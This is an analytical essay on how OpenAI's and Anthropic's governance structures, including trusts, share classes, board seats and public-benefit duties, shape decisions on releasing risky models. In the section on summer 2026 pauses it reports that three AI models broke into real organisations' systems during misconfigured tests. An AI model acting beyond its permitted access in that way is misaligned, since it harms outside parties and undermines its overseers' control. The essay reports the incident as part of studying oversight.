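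A listing would also let far more shareholders sue over how OpenAI balances its duties, because the minimum stake would fall from about $17 billion, at the June valuation, to $2 million. They might sue to enforce the mission or to argue that the mission-only rule is invalid. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm before it lists that the Class N powers and the Committee's contract will survive. Securities law generally requires a company to publish its charter and most important contracts when it lists, so the Committee's contract may then become public.

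OpenAI has not set a date for listing its shares. When asked in November whether the company would be ready to list in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, answered "I think so. Yes" (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

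## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation with directors chosen by a trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. All seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI, but they structured Anthropic differently. It has been a PBC since 2021, with no charity above it. Since 2023, a trust has held stock that pays nothing but elects directors. With the listing, the founders gained a share that also pays nothing but carries just over half the votes on most other matters. If the trust and the founders disagree about a model, the outcome may depend on a single board seat.

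### A purpose that includes building AI

Under Anthropic's 2021 charter, the company's public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Willison (2026) found this wording in copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. Later versions end with "the long term benefit of humanity" instead, which makes it easier for directors to consider harm to people not yet born.

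Both versions treat developing advanced AI as part of the public benefit, so directors can cite "responsibly" to argue for holding back a model or "develop" to argue for releasing it. Anthropic's directors must also balance the public benefit against stockholders' returns in safety decisions, whereas OpenAI's directors must not consider returns in such decisions.

### Trustees without a stake

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust's only asset in the company is a single Class T share, which it cannot sell and which earns nothing. The trust would therefore lose no money if a delay lowered Anthropic's value, whereas a delay that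 cut OpenAI's value by 3% would cost the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars.

The trust had four trustees in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

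None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his blog thezvi, thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters less if the trustees mainly choose directors, since they can choose people who know more about AI safety than they do. But they also advise Anthropic's leaders on the risks of AI, which requires them to understand the subject themselves.

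The fifth seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move may not have affected anything he did as a trustee, but the ban on financial stakes still allows trustees to hope for a well-paid job at the company. A rule that trustees could not work for Anthropic for two years after leaving would address that problem.

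The founders also helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Five weeks with a majority

In 2023 Anthropic said the trust's right to elect directors would grow in steps as time passed and the company raised money, and would cover a majority of the board within four years. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes one clause that depended on the board finding that the company had raised $6 billion in total.

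The trust took longer to fill its board seats than to gain the right to fill them. Its first director, Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic appoints Netflix Chairman Reed Hastings to AI startup's board of directors*. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April. Directors chosen by the trust then held four of the seven seats for about five weeks, until Kreps resigned in May.

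His seat was still vacant on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the charter then in force. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all voted against these three, the vote would be tied 3–3, and the charter gave the chief executive a second vote to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

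Earlier charters also limited the power of the trust's majority. On matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, the board needed approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of all directors. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's directors would have needed a fifth vote. The September 2026 amendment removed this clause, though loops thinks the investors' agreement probably still gave Razavi some powers.

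### Five classes of stock

The listing replaced the old mix of common and preferred stock with five classes, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes from the amended prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
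| T | The trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

General matters include mergers, stockholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. An investor who bought a tenth of all Class A shares would have 4.99% of the votes on these matters, because the whole class shares 49.9%. The founders would win even if every Class A holder opposed them, because the Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. By comparison, Mark Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta if he sold enough of his ten-vote shares.

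Amodei cannot direct that share alone. Each founder who remains a member of Founder LLC has one vote, and the majority decides, so four of the seven can control the result. Financial Express reports that each founder has between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options and stock not yet earned. Four founders together therefore have an interest in only about 7% of the company.

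In the earlier example of two bidders, stockholders of an ordinary PBC could vote down a sale to the careful bidder. At Anthropic, they could do so only if the founders agreed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder.

The balance on the board again matters more than the founders' 50.1% of the stockholder vote, because the founders cannot use their votes to change the charter unless the board has approved the change first. If the trust's side had four votes on the board, it could block an attempt to end Anthropic's PBC status. If the founders' side had four, it could approve the change, and the founders could then carry the stockholder vote too, unless the charter required a larger majority.

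### The seventh seat

Reports differ on how many directors the trust controls after the listing. Stokel-Walker counts four whom it can appoint and remove. According to the Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the trust has only three seats outright. It also nominates a seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

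The two accounts are consistent if the seventh seat is a Class T seat with an extra condition. The prospectus's wording, that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" Class T directors, allows for such a condition. Mowshowitz also calls one of the Class T seats "trickier". The AP account is more specific and safer to use for counting votes.

On that version, the listing gave the founders more power over the board and the trust less. Razavi's seat had belonged to the preferred stockholders, and the founders can now fill all three seats outside Class T with their 50.1%. The trust used to fill four seats on its own. It now fills three, and needs the committee's approval to fill a fourth.

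Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, which can refuse the trust's nominee.

Suppose the board has to decide whether to release a model that its testers consider dangerous. The three directors whom the trust elected outright want to wait, and the three elected by stockholders want to release it:

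| Seventh director | Votes to wait | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to wait | 4 | 3 | The model waits |
| Wants to release | 3 | 4 | Anthropic releases it |
| Seat vacant | 3 | 3, plus the chief executive's second vote | Anthropic releases it |

The last row assumes that the listing charter kept the old rule on ties. If it did not, a 3–3 vote would change nothing, and the result would depend on whether executives needed the board's permission to release the model.

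The trust could dismiss any of its three directors, but that would not help here because all three already agree with it. It would need to replace the seventh director, and the founders' committee could refuse. The need for the committee's consent protects the seventh director from the trust, and no account describes a way for the founders to remove her on their own. Once in office, she could therefore be the most independent person on the board.

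If one of the trust's own directors had favoured release, the board would have voted against waiting even with the seventh director's support. The trust could replace that director and ask for another vote, if the model had not already been released. But the trust could not simply instruct the directors it chose, because they owe the balancing duty to the company and are not the trust's delegates.

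Dismissing the chief executive would take the same four votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can do this only through the directors it elects. With the seventh seat empty, they would need the vote of a director the trust did not elect, unless Amodei or one of his allies stayed out of the decision.

The board might also never vote on a model release, because a board may leave product decisions to executives. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring decisions on releases to go to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a stated power to halt a release, but Anthropic directors who wanted that power would first have to win a vote to take the decision away from management.

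Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard. Since the trust chose both men, the committee could investigate a model without any founder's help. It could at least make sure the whole board read the testers' report before a release.

### Who could override the trust before the listing

From the beginning, Anthropic reserved a way to overrule the trust. The "failsafe" provisions it described allowed changes to the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority of stockholders agreed. The required majority was to increase as the trust gained seats. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and regard it as protection against trustees who harm both investors and the mission.

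In late 2025, stockholders could use it in two ways. Holders of 85% of the voting stock could act together, or three groups could agree: holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Google and Amazon could not take part because they held no voting shares.

The second route required six of the seven founders to agree, if their holdings were as equal then as they are now. Each would have owned about a seventh of the founders' shares, so five would have had 71%, which was too little. Any two founders could therefore have blocked investors from using this route against the trust.

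Changing the charter's clauses on the trust was harder still because it also required the approval of three-quarters of the board, Stein-Perlman's site ailabwatch reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so two objectors could block the change.

In the charter of September 2026, by contrast, loops found no clause that let stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. He presumed that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, still contained a way to dissolve the trust.

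That agreement would show how a trustee can lose the position and who besides the trustees has a say in appointments. The voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the trust can elect to the board. loops thought Anthropic might publish both during the listing, although the trust itself has no duty to file anything publicly. He did find one useful right in the charter, which required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This would give the trust time to raise the matter with its directors.

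### Who can override it now

After the listing, power seems to have shifted away from the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He explains that employees' votes on such special matters come from their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

Under the kill switch, a large majority of investors could remove trustees who cost them too much money. Now the people who run the company and work there apparently hold that power, and outside investors do not. Trustees therefore have less to fear from investors who want faster growth and more to fear from the founders, whose decisions they are supposed to watch.

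Employees might restrain the founders. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no vote but brought Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, weighted towards people who plan to give their stock away and who may care more about the company's purpose than its share price. But they work for the founders, and most of the stock they have not pledged is worth more if the company grows quickly. An employee who believes Anthropic is the most careful of the leading AI companies may also think that slowing it down is bad for the world.

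The trust's protection therefore depends on how large a majority the employees' vote requires. A popular chief executive could probably get half of the Class E votes, but if the founders needed four-fifths, a fairly small group of worried researchers could protect the trust.

### When the founders' share lapses

The founders keep their 50.1% only while at least three of the seven hold on to their stock, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, citing a report by The Information. Control could become very concentrated before they fall below that minimum. If only three founders remained as voting members of Founder LLC, two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, could direct the Class F share.

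When the Class F share expires, the employees' Class E shares will expire too, ending the joint power to overrule the trust. Public investors will then gradually elect the directors outside Class T. The Standard reports that the board will be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term.

If the three seats that stockholders fill are spread evenly across those groups, a buyer who acquired every Class A share could win one seat in the first year but would need until the third year to win all three, and would then hold only three of the seven seats. Craigslist used a staggered board to keep eBay from winning a single seat. Anthropic's staggered board, together with the four seats the trust fills, would keep a new owner from taking control of the board.

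By then, the trust would hold the most power at Anthropic. The founders' control is therefore partly transitional, though it may last through the years that matter most. Mowshowitz expects the share to lapse well after the time when Anthropic itself expects AI to be far more capable than people.

The company has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions impose only the balancing duty, which few people can enforce.

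### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied the training of more powerful models to safety measures. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in the newsletter itbb, quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. A longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Ulysses had himself bound to the mast.

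A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company was free to drop the pledge because it was in a policy, which is much easier to change than a charter.

The policy had required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so both bodies had an opportunity to object, but the new version took effect. The trust's directors were not yet a majority, because Narasimhan joined only in April. The trust could still have shown its disapproval afterwards by replacing its directors, but it did not. Hastings and Liddell were still in office in October, and Kreps had chosen to leave, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest.

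The trustees may have agreed with the change. A trust devoted to humanity's long-term benefit need not reject the argument that a pause by one careful company could let a careless one take the lead. The trustees' private advice could also have changed the text in ways that outsiders cannot see. Still, the trust's existence did not keep a safety commitment in place once the company's leaders wanted to drop it. If Anthropic had put the pledge in its charter, or in a contract that only the trust could waive, the trustees would have had to give or refuse their consent.

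### The dispute with the Department of War

In the same week, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War to lift its bans on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a ruling on 27 August found the department's action to be unlawful retaliation.

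By refusing, Anthropic risked losing the government and its contractors as customers. PBC status let directors defend the refusal by citing the people whom surveillance would harm. An ordinary board could probably have defended it too, because many of Anthropic's employees and customers would have been dismayed if it had given in.

Amodei announced the refusal himself. The refusal is good evidence that the founders will give up a lot for a principle, which supports their claim to be suitable guardians of the mission. It is much weaker evidence that the trust works, because a company the founders controlled completely could have done the same. Together with the change of policy a few days earlier, it suggests that whether a commitment survives depends a good deal on whether the founders still believe in it.

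### The pauses of summer 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company wrote in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

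Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its pledge to do so. The pause gives some support to the founders' argument for judgement over fixed rules, although it followed an embarrassing failure and did not cover all training.

The trust's directors could not have imposed the pause alone. Kreps's seat was empty all summer, so they had three of the six votes, and Amodei could break a tie. They may have pressed for the pause and persuaded the others, or they may have heard of it only after the executives had decided. Board minutes would show which happened, but companies rarely publish them.

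The trust had the right to a fourth director during a summer in which Anthropic's models attacked outsiders, but it left the seat empty for more than four months. A suitable candidate may have been hard to find, since a director of an AI company worth about a trillion dollars needs to be both knowledgeable and free of conflicts, but filling seats is the trust's main power.

### The case for the founders' control

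Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020, have stayed together since, and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Because they vote as a group, no single person has the kind of power Elon Musk has at SpaceX.

The pledge reduces the founders' financial interest but leaves it large. At the offering price of $83, an average founder's listed shares were worth about $20 billion, so the fifth that remains after the donations would be worth about $4 billion. If delaying a model cut the share price by 3%, that founder would personally lose about $120 million, and the charities would lose four times as much. Both losses would give the founder a reason to release the model.

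Anthropic also built its structure to avoid a sudden crisis. After Altman's dismissal, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board, so they have to work through directors, who, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, must take stockholders into account.

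Defenders can add that each of the two special shares guards against risks the other would leave open. Without the founders' votes, public investors could fill three seats with people who cared only about returns, and an investor with a large stake could begin a campaign against the trust. Nothing would stop the founders from changing their minds if the trust did not exist. The prospectus also warns buyers that Anthropic may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its mission.

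### The case against it

Critics answer that the trust is weakest in a disagreement with the founders, when it is most needed. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with management would first have to replace directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority". The trust probably could not stop the founders from releasing a dangerous model, because of the same features that make a repeat of OpenAI's crisis unlikely.

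Mowshowitz is also concerned about what the founders want. He reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems speed up the development of their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He notes that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If he is right, the founders could sincerely believe in the mission and still oppose a delay that a more cautious trustee would want.

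Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much. The trust has given little reason for that fear so far, since it has not dismissed a director or publicly forced a decision on the company. Its weak position makes reckless intervention unlikely, although it will have fewer restraints once the founders' share is gone.

On the published terms, the founders would win a serious dispute with the trust today, as the critics say. They control three seats, can refuse a candidate for the seventh, and may be able to overrule the trust if the employees agree. The trust's best opportunity is the seventh seat, because the founders can reject its candidate but cannot install their own. The trust could nominate someone who knows the field well and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on safety. If the committee refused, the trustees could propose another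 such person and publish their reasons, which would show investors and employees how much independence the founders would accept.

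## One safety decision under six structures

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in so many ways that their records can't show how much any one part of a company's structure matters. The effect of each part is easier to see in an invented case where six boards face the same choice and differ only in what their directors must weigh and who chose them.

An AI company worth $1 trillion has finished training a model. Another six months of testing would cost its stockholders $10 billion and its customers $2 billion. A disaster would wipe out the company and do another $4 trillion of damage to everyone else. The testers agree that waiting would make a disaster less likely, but their estimates of the reduction range from 0.1 to 2 percentage points.

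A loss of $10 billion would hurt a leading AI company without endangering it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and at the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Dividing the cost of waiting by the damage from a disaster gives the reduction in risk at which waiting breaks even:

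| Whose losses count | Cost of waiting | Damage from a disaster | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders only | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| Stockholders, customers and the public | $12 billion | $5 trillion | 0.24 points |
| Customers and the public | $2 billion | $4 trillion | 0.05 points |

If waiting cuts the risk by more than one percentage point, even stockholders gain from it. Between 0.24 points and one point, stockholders do better if the company releases the model, but people as a whole do better if it waits. At half a point, for example, waiting spares stockholders $5 billion of expected damage but costs them $10 billion. It spares people as a whole $25 billion and costs them $12 billion.

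Each company is a Delaware corporation whose executives have brought the decision to a board of seven directors with one vote each. The last company in the table resembles OpenAI in that a nonprofit chooses all the directors. Its charter goes further than OpenAI's and lets them consider only public safety when they decide on a release.

| Structure | May the board wait? | Must it? | Who can sue over the decision | Who can replace the directors |
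|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company, investors choose all seven | Yes, for a reason tied to stockholders' returns | No | Any stockholder, on the company's behalf | Stockholders |
| Ordinary company, a safety foundation chooses two | Yes, for the same kind of reason | No | Any stockholder, on the company's behalf | Stockholders for five, the foundation for two |
| PBC, investors choose all seven | Yes, and it can cite the public danger | No | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company | Stockholders |
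| PBC, a safety foundation chooses two | Yes, and it can cite the public danger | No | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company | Stockholders for five, the foundation for two |
| PBC, a trust chooses four | Yes, and it can cite the public danger | No | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company | Stockholders for three, the trust for four |
| PBC with a safety-only charter | Yes | Yes, if it finds that waiting is safer | Stockholders, and attorneys general through the nonprofit | The nonprofit |

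### The two ordinary companies

The investor-elected board can delay the release if it believes waiting will pay off for stockholders. If the directors think the reduction in risk is below one point, they can also count the cost of smaller incidents, which drive away customers without destroying the company. A court would be very unlikely to question their figures. Investors could still vote the directors out soon, because most major US companies now elect every director each year, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes. The board could instead release the model with just as little legal risk.

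At the company with two foundation directors, whether they can vote to wait depends on how dangerous they think the model is. One who expects waiting to cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points can vote for it out of loyalty to stockholders, since it would cost them $10 billion but spare them $15 billion of expected damage. If she expects a cut of only half a point, waiting would leave stockholders $5 billion worse off by her own estimate. The *Guilbeau* ruling confirmed that she owes them the same loyalty as her colleagues do, so she can't vote to wait just because the foundation or the public would want it. She might get away with it by keeping her reasons to herself, but she would be evading her duty.

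She would also need the votes of two investor-chosen directors, who will want to hear about returns. If she studies the testers' work and persuades her colleagues that the true figure is closer to two points than to a tenth of a point, the whole board may wait.

### The three PBCs with a balancing duty

The law firm Wachtell Lipton writes in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests, but the law does not dictate the result. At half a point, the board can record that waiting is worth $25 billion to everyone and costs $12 billion, and still release the model.

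PBC directors can be much franker about their reasons than ordinary directors. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by The Straits Times, warns of decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". An ordinary board could defend giving up short-term profit, but it would lose its usual defence if it admitted that stockholders would also lose over the long term.

If investors choose the whole board, though, they have little reason to pick people who will use this freedom. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit that owns shares in Patagonia, one of the best-known PBCs. He told Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely", because boards have so much leeway in running the business and reporting on it. Latsonas adds that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue over a PBC's neglect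 of its purpose. That power has a clear basis at OpenAI, whose parent is a charity, but is doubtful for other PBCs, since the statute provides only for suits by stockholders.

Two foundation directors at a PBC can argue openly for the public, and the law lets their five colleagues take those arguments into account. But the law does not require the board to wait, and the foundation directors need two more votes for a majority. If all five colleagues disagree, they can outvote the foundation directors five to two.

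If a trust chooses four of the seven directors and all four want to wait, they can delay the release without the other three, who are the only directors investors can replace. But if two of the trust's directors join those three in favouring release, the company releases the model by five votes to two. The trust can then choose new directors, but the model may already be in use.

It is also unclear who would act if the trustees were careless. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that its trust agreement lets the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that these parties might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

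### A charter that allows only safety

The directors with a safety-only charter have to ignore the $10 billion. If they conclude that waiting would reduce the risk by even a tenth of a point, they must wait. Taken literally, this rule could delay the release indefinitely, because further testing after the six months would probably still make the model slightly safer.

OpenAI's charter avoids this by requiring directors to consider its mission, which includes the benefits of AI. They could count the $2 billion that customers lose, and waiting would then be worthwhile at any reduction above 0.05 points, which is lower than every estimate the testers gave. But directors who want to release the model can dispute the estimates, or argue that a less careful rival will take its place. Directors chosen by investors would probably accept such arguments more easily, even under the same charter.

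The terms may also change. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure makes it hard for the company to go public at a good valuation, it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### How the two tools interact

The half-point case shows why each tool is weak without the other. Foundation directors at an ordinary company may want to wait, but they owe their loyalty to stockholders, who would lose from a delay. A PBC board chosen by investors can legally wait for the public's sake, but probably nobody on it is inclined to insist. Both companies would probably release the model on schedule. A PBC where a trust chose most of the directors has people who want to wait and can honestly record why.

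Anthropic's founders seem to have designed the company with this in mind. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". Anthropic was already a PBC when it created the trust, but it wrote that it wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit and the public benefit, which the balancing duty had not supplied.

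In practice the two tools depend on each other somewhat less. Some investor-chosen directors care a great deal about public safety, and courts defer to boards so much that foundation directors at an ordinary company could often vote to wait without consequences. The gap matters most when directors follow their lawyers' advice carefully, or when someone offers to buy the company and the board must justify its choice in court.

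### Will these boards do too little?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards profit despite their unusual structures. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments.

They explain this with a hypothetical bidder who offers $110 for shares worth $100 and plans to raise profits by cutting safety work. A stockholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would pay $5,000 to prevent the takeover, but if her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth just 50 cents to her. Other stockholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins. Boards that want to stay in office therefore cut the safety work before any bidder appears.

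Anthropic and OpenAI have largely closed off this route, because their investors cannot choose most of the board. The chapter argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people. Their employees and largest suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders", also own valuable stakes and, unlike ordinary stockholders, can cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or supplies.

OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 is the main evidence. Three months later, employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman had said that without Microsoft's servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". Anthropic depends on suppliers too. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage". A delay would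 reduce Anthropic's revenue, but it would still owe these amounts.

According to the chapter, employees paid only a salary tend to prefer a stable employer to a risky one. Those who also own shares find a gamble more attractive, because they gain a lot if it succeeds. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the European studies of employee directors to AI companies, where many employees own stock.

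But the chapter's argument fits some decisions better than others. The $10 billion delay would cost an employee with $2 million of shares about $20,000, which is hardly worth resigning over. OpenAI's safety committee has also reportedly delayed models without a revolt. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause training supports the chapter's prediction better, since it happened without any open threat from employees or suppliers.

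The chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares that depend on the company's safety record, as judged by an outside body. Suppose the same employee would lose $200,000 of those shares after a disaster. If waiting cuts the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, it saves her an expected $1,000, far less than the $20,000 it costs her. To offset that cost, the award would have to depend on more common failures, such as models escaping their test environments. If waiting cut the chance of such a failure by ten percentage points, it would save her an expected $20,000 and she would break even.

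Another suggestion is to raise money through bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, or through debt that turns into stock if it abandons them. The company could then pay employees and suppliers in cash, and stockholders would lose money if it gave up its purpose. The obstacle is finding enough lenders who care about safety to finance a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing.

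Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, is more encouraging. The chapter reports that these companies have been fairly profitable, and that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from dominating the managers' decisions. Anthropic's trustees have that separation, but at OpenAI nine people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's.

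### Will they do too much?

Mission guardians are people whom investors did not choose but who can override them. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and gain nothing if the company prospers. They conclude that guardians "can be worse than useless" and at worst cause "double trouble", harming investors and defeating their own mission. Fried and Reiter's examples are the Israeli licence at Ben & Jerry's and Altman's dismissal at OpenAI, after which some of the people most concerned with safety left to start competing companies.

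The same thing could happen in the invented case. Suppose four directors chosen by the trust delay the model, and two months later a rival releases a similar one with less testing. Customers switch to the rival, and some of the best researchers follow. If the delay lowers the chance of a disaster at this company by half a percentage point but raises the chance of one at the rival by a full point, the directors have increased the danger to the public. They should therefore consider what rivals would do before they vote, even though they would largely be guessing.

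Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and the harm at OpenAI is hard to establish. Investors who kept their stakes made large gains, as its valuation rose from about $86 billion in late 2023 to $852 billion by June 2026. Researchers had other reasons to leave in the months after Altman returned, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be if the directors had not acted.

Both episodes also fit the explanation that the guardians had enough power to start a conflict but not to win it, because Unilever controlled the contracts and OpenAI's employees could quit. A founder who accepted this explanation would give guardians more specific powers, such as a veto over a single release, so that they could act without risking the whole company.

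Fried and Reiter prefer a kill switch held by investors, like Anthropic's original one. If the switch required 85% of the votes, investors probably wouldn't use it over the $10 billion delay. The net expected loss to stockholders at half a point is only $5 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value, and few investors would organise a campaign over that. They might well do so if the trustees halted all releases for years. Such a switch would discourage extreme decisions while allowing ordinary caution.

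Who can remove a guardian matters as much as how many votes removal takes. Fried and Reiter expected other companies to copy Anthropic's version of this power. But since the listing, Anthropic's founders and employees have apparently held it, so the people who can remove a cautious guardian may be the ones who want to release the model.

### Weiss's doubts about aligned structuring

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for designs like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which distribute control and profits so that the public interest comes before returns. He is sceptical of these designs. He thinks they are worth encouraging only if they improve decisions and do not deter so much investment and talent that society loses more than it gains.

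Part of his argument resembles the one about superstakeholders. Founders know the technology, and investors and suppliers control money and computers, so outsiders who hold a majority of the board may still give way to them. Even outsiders who care only about the public might give way if the company would otherwise collapse. At the company with four trust-chosen directors, the founders could threaten to leave, or treat the release as a management decision and never ask the board.

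He also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a lack of competence. The outsiders may have no money at stake but misread the testers' report, and a founder who has built several models may be better able to judge whether waiting would cut the risk by two points or a tenth of a point. This is a weakness, but insiders make serious mistakes too, as OpenAI did when it kept running its hacking tests in the summer of 2026 despite earlier warnings. A foundation or trust can also choose specialists, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano.

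Weiss thinks the PBC form adds little, since courts already allow ordinary directors to spend money on safety. Investors can promise not to sue over certain decisions, and a charter can give a safety-minded stockholder a veto. He is largely right about a six-month delay, which an ordinary board could easily defend. The form makes more difference when a board sells the company or wants to say openly that a decision will leave stockholders worse off.

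He is also unconvinced by caps on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until 2025. Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies often invest to gain access to a technology, so a cap on their returns may not change what they want. Caps can even make investors less patient. Suppose an investor has a stake worth $99 million and a cap of $100 million. A delay would cost her $1 million now and have an even chance of adding $20 million later. Without the cap, she would gain $9 million on average by waiting. With the cap, she would end up with $100 million or $98 million, so she would gain nothing on average.

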